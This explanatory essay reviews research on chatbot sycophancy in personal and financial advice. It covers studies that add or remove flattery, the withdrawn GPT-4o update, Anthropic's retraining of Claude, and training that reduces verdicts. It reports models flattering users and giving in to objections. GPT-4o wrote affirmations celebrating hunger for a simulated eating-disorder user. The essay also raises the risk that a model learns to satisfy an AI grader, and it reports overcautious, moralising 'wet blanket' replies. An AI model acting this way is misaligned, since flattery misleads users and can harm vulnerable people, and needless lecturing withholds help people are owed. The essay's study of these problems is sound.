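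Financial advice from models can vary a great deal with a single answer about risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that when a household's answer to a question about risk changed and everything else stayed the same, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points. Repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that stated tolerance for risk dominated models' investment advice, while age, income and the need for ready cash made little difference. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who describe themselves as cautious could therefore get much the same portfolio. Letting the models search the web improved diversification but made the recommendations more alike across clients.

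Answers also vary with how people word their questions. Choukhmane and colleagues found that women's and men's questions led to different investment advice. Such variation can keep answers diverse across a population while each person still gets a one-sided answer.

### When a shared answer is a loss

Many people who ask a chatbot about a personal problem would otherwise have asked nobody, because it was late at night or they were embarrassed. For them, even a standard answer adds views they would not have heard. The range of views in the population shrinks only if the chatbot replaces more varied advice.

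Nothing is lost when everyone gets the same correct answer. If a hundred people ask how much notice they must give, or which of two identical funds has lower fees, different answers would only mean that some of them had been misinformed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper mainly about hiring, argues that the risk of planting a single crop is not enough reason to think that relying on one algorithm is bad. It also doubts that a shared algorithm makes an applicant more likely to be rejected everywhere, which is a common worry.

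Suppose any adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong about the job market. If a hundred people ask a hundred independent advisers, about ten of them get bad advice. If they all ask the same chatbot, there is a 90% chance that none of them gets bad advice and a 10% chance that they all do. The expected number of people who get bad advice is ten either way, so someone who cares only about her own odds has no reason to prefer the independent advisers.

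The shared mistake does more damage when people's choices affect one another. A hundred people who retrain for the same occupation will compete for the same vacancies. A shared mistake is also harder to discover, because if everyone quits, there is nobody who stayed to compare with. Second opinions become less useful too, because they may come from the same source. The bookkeeper may ring her sister and a former colleague, hear the same advice from both, and feel reassured, without knowing that each of them had asked a chatbot the week before.

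## Whether users want agreement and what developers have changed

Because so many people ask the same few chatbots, one update can change the advice they all get. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the new version agreed with users far too readily, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

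### What went wrong with GPT-4o

Besides giving users extra compliments, the new version, by OpenAI's own account, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. If the bookkeeper had asked about resigning that weekend, ChatGPT might well have encouraged her.

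OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

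None of OpenAI's pre-release checks measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it, which it later described as "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later post, it added that it would test for sycophancy and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users rated the model well. It also admitted that personal advice had not been a priority, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

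Users' response to OpenAI's trial before the release raises a concern beyond this one update, because companies that compete for users may keep adding flattery if people like it. But the trial can't show that people liked the flattery itself, since they may have liked the other changes.

### Choosing between three chatbots

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which also reports the three-week trial of flattering chatbots. In the paper's fifth study, 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of three unlabeled chatbots, in random order. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

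People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. The remaining choices split fairly evenly between the other two chatbots. The result did not depend on the topic or on which chatbot people tried first.

People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. So people who choose flattery don't seem to mistake it for better advice. They may want something else from the conversation, such as sympathy.

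Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, which is enough for people to feel understood but hardly enough for them to tire of praise. More importantly, nobody could choose an ordinary chatbot, because the neutral one was again GPT-4o with its usual validation removed. The study shows that many people prefer a lot of affirmation to almost none, but not that they want more than chatbots already give them.

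### Adding flattery to an ordinary chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann made the missing comparison in their study of thirty decisions. Participants also rated each conversation with the ordinary or the more sycophantic chatbot, and said whether they would want the same one for a later decision. Some did get the chatbot they asked for, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but they suggest that people don't want extra flattery. The choice of model mattered more. People rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were about five percentage points more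 likely to want to use it again. A company that wants to keep its users probably gains more by improving the model than by adding praise.

If companies were competing to flatter users, newer models should also be more sycophantic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 other models, the first few released were somewhat more balanced than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. About three-quarters of the models were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less one-sided than its more sycophantic one.

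That is good evidence against a steady rise, at least for small economic decisions. The test used only first replies, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced and gives in when the user objects. It also used the interface for software developers, and Klem and Peters found that consumer apps can behave quite differently. Users may still want more flattery despite the flat trend, since companies may have held back to protect their reputations after the trouble with GPT-4o.

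### Taking flattery away

Naveed and Fain compared the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with the one told to put accuracy before agreement and two others told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. They first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly objected to the model's answers to factual questions and supported a wrong answer. In another, the model judged the same conflict twice, once from each side.

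| Version | Final answers that were correct after the objections | Conflicts in which it cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 62.7% |

All four scored about equally well on a general knowledge test in which nobody objected to the answers, so the instructions changed how far the model yielded to objections without affecting its general knowledge.

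The 200 people who discussed policies with these versions liked the accuracy-first one least, although it was the most reliable. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, even though it was instructed to stay respectful. Neither of the agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

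Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, but their participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers. Accuracy was measured on factual questions, while the ratings came from conversations about matters such as a four-day week, where people can reasonably disagree. People may also have disliked the way the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement more than the disagreement itself, and the experiment can't separate the two because it varied them together.

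In a second experiment, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version of the chatbot they used. A company that made its chatbot franker could therefore lose approval without users seeing any benefit, at least on an easy task.

### Why the results can all be right

People may like some agreement but not want much more than they now get. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. Suppose people's average satisfaction out of 10 is 6 with a challenging chatbot, 7 with a neutral one, 8.5 with an ordinary one and 8.3 with a very flattering one. That would explain why the flattering chatbot rated highest in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, which left out the ordinary one, while the ordinary one came out slightly ahead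 in Conlon and Schwardmann's, which compared only those two. Naveed and Fain found that ratings dropped when they made the chatbot less agreeable than usual and hardly changed when they made it more agreeable.

The subject of the conversation may explain part of the difference instead. Flattery matters little to someone deciding how many tables of numbers to count, whereas the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study discussed their own problems. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also less interested in talking to a chatbot about moral decisions than about other kinds. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to let people discuss their own problems with both an ordinary chatbot and a more flattering one, then ask them to choose between the two.

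On either explanation, companies have little reason to make chatbots much more sycophantic for everyday decisions, but also little commercial reason to make them less so. Competition may therefore keep sycophancy at its current level.

Users are divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in 9.5% of the online discussions it examined, and positive feelings about it or related behaviour in 10.0%. One person blamed ChatGPT's praise for convincing them that a project would succeed. Companies can evidently lose users' trust by flattering them as well as by disagreeing with them.

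In its first post, OpenAI proposed dealing with such differences by letting users choose among several default personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since most of their participants chose the flattering one when they could. The choice would still help people who want to hear objections, though those people may need it least.

### Retraining Claude for personal guidance

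Anthropic changed the model instead of leaving the choice to users. After finding that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, the company looked at what people had said just before Claude gave in. Some had criticised Claude's first assessment, and others had given a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship problems for training. Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

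Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave each new model part of such a conversation as though the model had written the earlier replies. This makes the test harder, because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other personal subjects.

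In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. It also used Claude to grade both the training and the results, so a model could learn to satisfy that grader without becoming equally frank by human standards. Nobody has shown that the people who talked to the newer model made better decisions.

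Reducing sycophancy may also make chatbots too negative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. But replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which the company calls "wet blanket" replies, had become slightly more common. It is unclear from the summary of results whether one change caused the other. A bookkeeper who has planned her exit carefully and gets a lecture about prudence might reasonably stop asking for advice.

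### Training a chatbot to give fewer verdicts

A chatbot can also leave more of the judgment to the user. Cheng and colleagues, who studied how often people ask for verdicts, tested two ways to do this. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", a reply that recommends doing one counts as a verdict, even if good evidence supports it, while one that describes PhD programmes or helps the person think the question through does not.

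The simpler method adds a sentence to the user's message stating what the user wants. When the sentence stated that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, all seven models gave fewer verdicts than without it. When it stated that the user wanted a fast answer, they gave more. When the researchers let the models guess the goal, the three commercial models guessed that the user wanted a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, compared with 8% or less for four small open models. That may help explain why the commercial models give more verdicts by default.

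The other method is further training. Cheng and colleagues trained the four open models on thousands of pairs of replies to prefer the reply in each pair that gave no verdict. This reduced verdicts by about as much as the added sentence did.

Replies from both methods did worse by the usual standards. A program that scores answer quality gave the lowest scores to the models that had cut verdicts most, partly because the retrained models asked more clarifying questions. The researchers also showed pairs of replies to 198 people, who preferred the one without a verdict 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help people develop their own interpretation, they chose the one without a verdict 53% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split.

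Approval did fall, but only slightly, and what people say they want depends on how researchers ask. Of the 52 people who had donated their chat histories, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with their own thinking, and six leaned towards being told what to do. The researchers did not test whether people who got fewer verdicts came to ask for fewer, or whether they made better decisions. A reply without a verdict can still be one-sided if every question in it is about how unhappy the bookkeeper is.

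Cheng and colleagues offer users a report on their own chat history. These reports led some of the donors to say they would ask for fewer verdicts. But people have to hand over years of private messages to get one, and some may prefer not to know what it shows.

### Asking for the opposing case

Users can try an easier remedy by telling the chatbot not to flatter them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two instructions that developers could place before a conversation. The gentler one asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing with it. The firmer one tells it to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate" and to point out missing evidence and better interpretations.

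Such instructions can work. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version kept far more correct answers than the ordinary version, but people rated it lower on respect, satisfaction and trust. None of the studies followed people long enough to see whether they gave up on a chatbot that disagreed with them, but those ratings suggest that some would. An instruction may also change the chatbot more than it changes the user. In the 2024 experiments on policy questions, people who used a dissenting chatbot asked questions almost as slanted as those of people who used a neutral one.

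Making a chatbot less likely to give in to pressure may also make it less responsive to good reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether models changed an answer when the user merely objected and when the user supplied real evidence. Methods that reduced the first kind of change often reduced the second as well. Suppose a chatbot tells the bookkeeper that five months of savings is too little. It should hold its position if she answers that it will probably be fine, but recalculate if she says her sister has offered her a free room. In the models studied, the two kinds of change seem to depend partly on the same internal components, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

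Developers also have to train models on cases in which the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data in which the user states a correct answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half, so that the model doesn't learn to disagree with everyone.

A chatbot that always disagreed would be a poor adviser because its advice would depend on the user's leaning as much as the advice of one that always agreed. It would urge the bookkeeper to stay because she wants to leave, but would tell a colleague in the same position to leave if he wanted to stay. In the number-guessing game, too, fewer people found the rule when the chatbot chose examples to contradict them than when the examples were random.

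The alternative, a chatbot that holds to its own view, raises a different objection. If its developer has trained it to favour caution, it will urge caution on everyone who is thinking of resigning, including people who have been too cautious for years. On questions of value, the developer has no better claim to the answer than the user. A flattering chatbot doesn't avoid this problem, because its developer also chose to let it take the user's side. But the objection is a good reason to ask a chatbot for the best case on each side instead of asking it to argue back.

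*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* proposes a middle course, in which the chatbot stays supportive by default but steps in when a user keeps seeking approval for a weak premise. It would sympathize when the bookkeeper complained about her manager, but bring up the rent when she asked for the third time whether she was right to leave. Nobody has tested in a trial whether this would help people decide.
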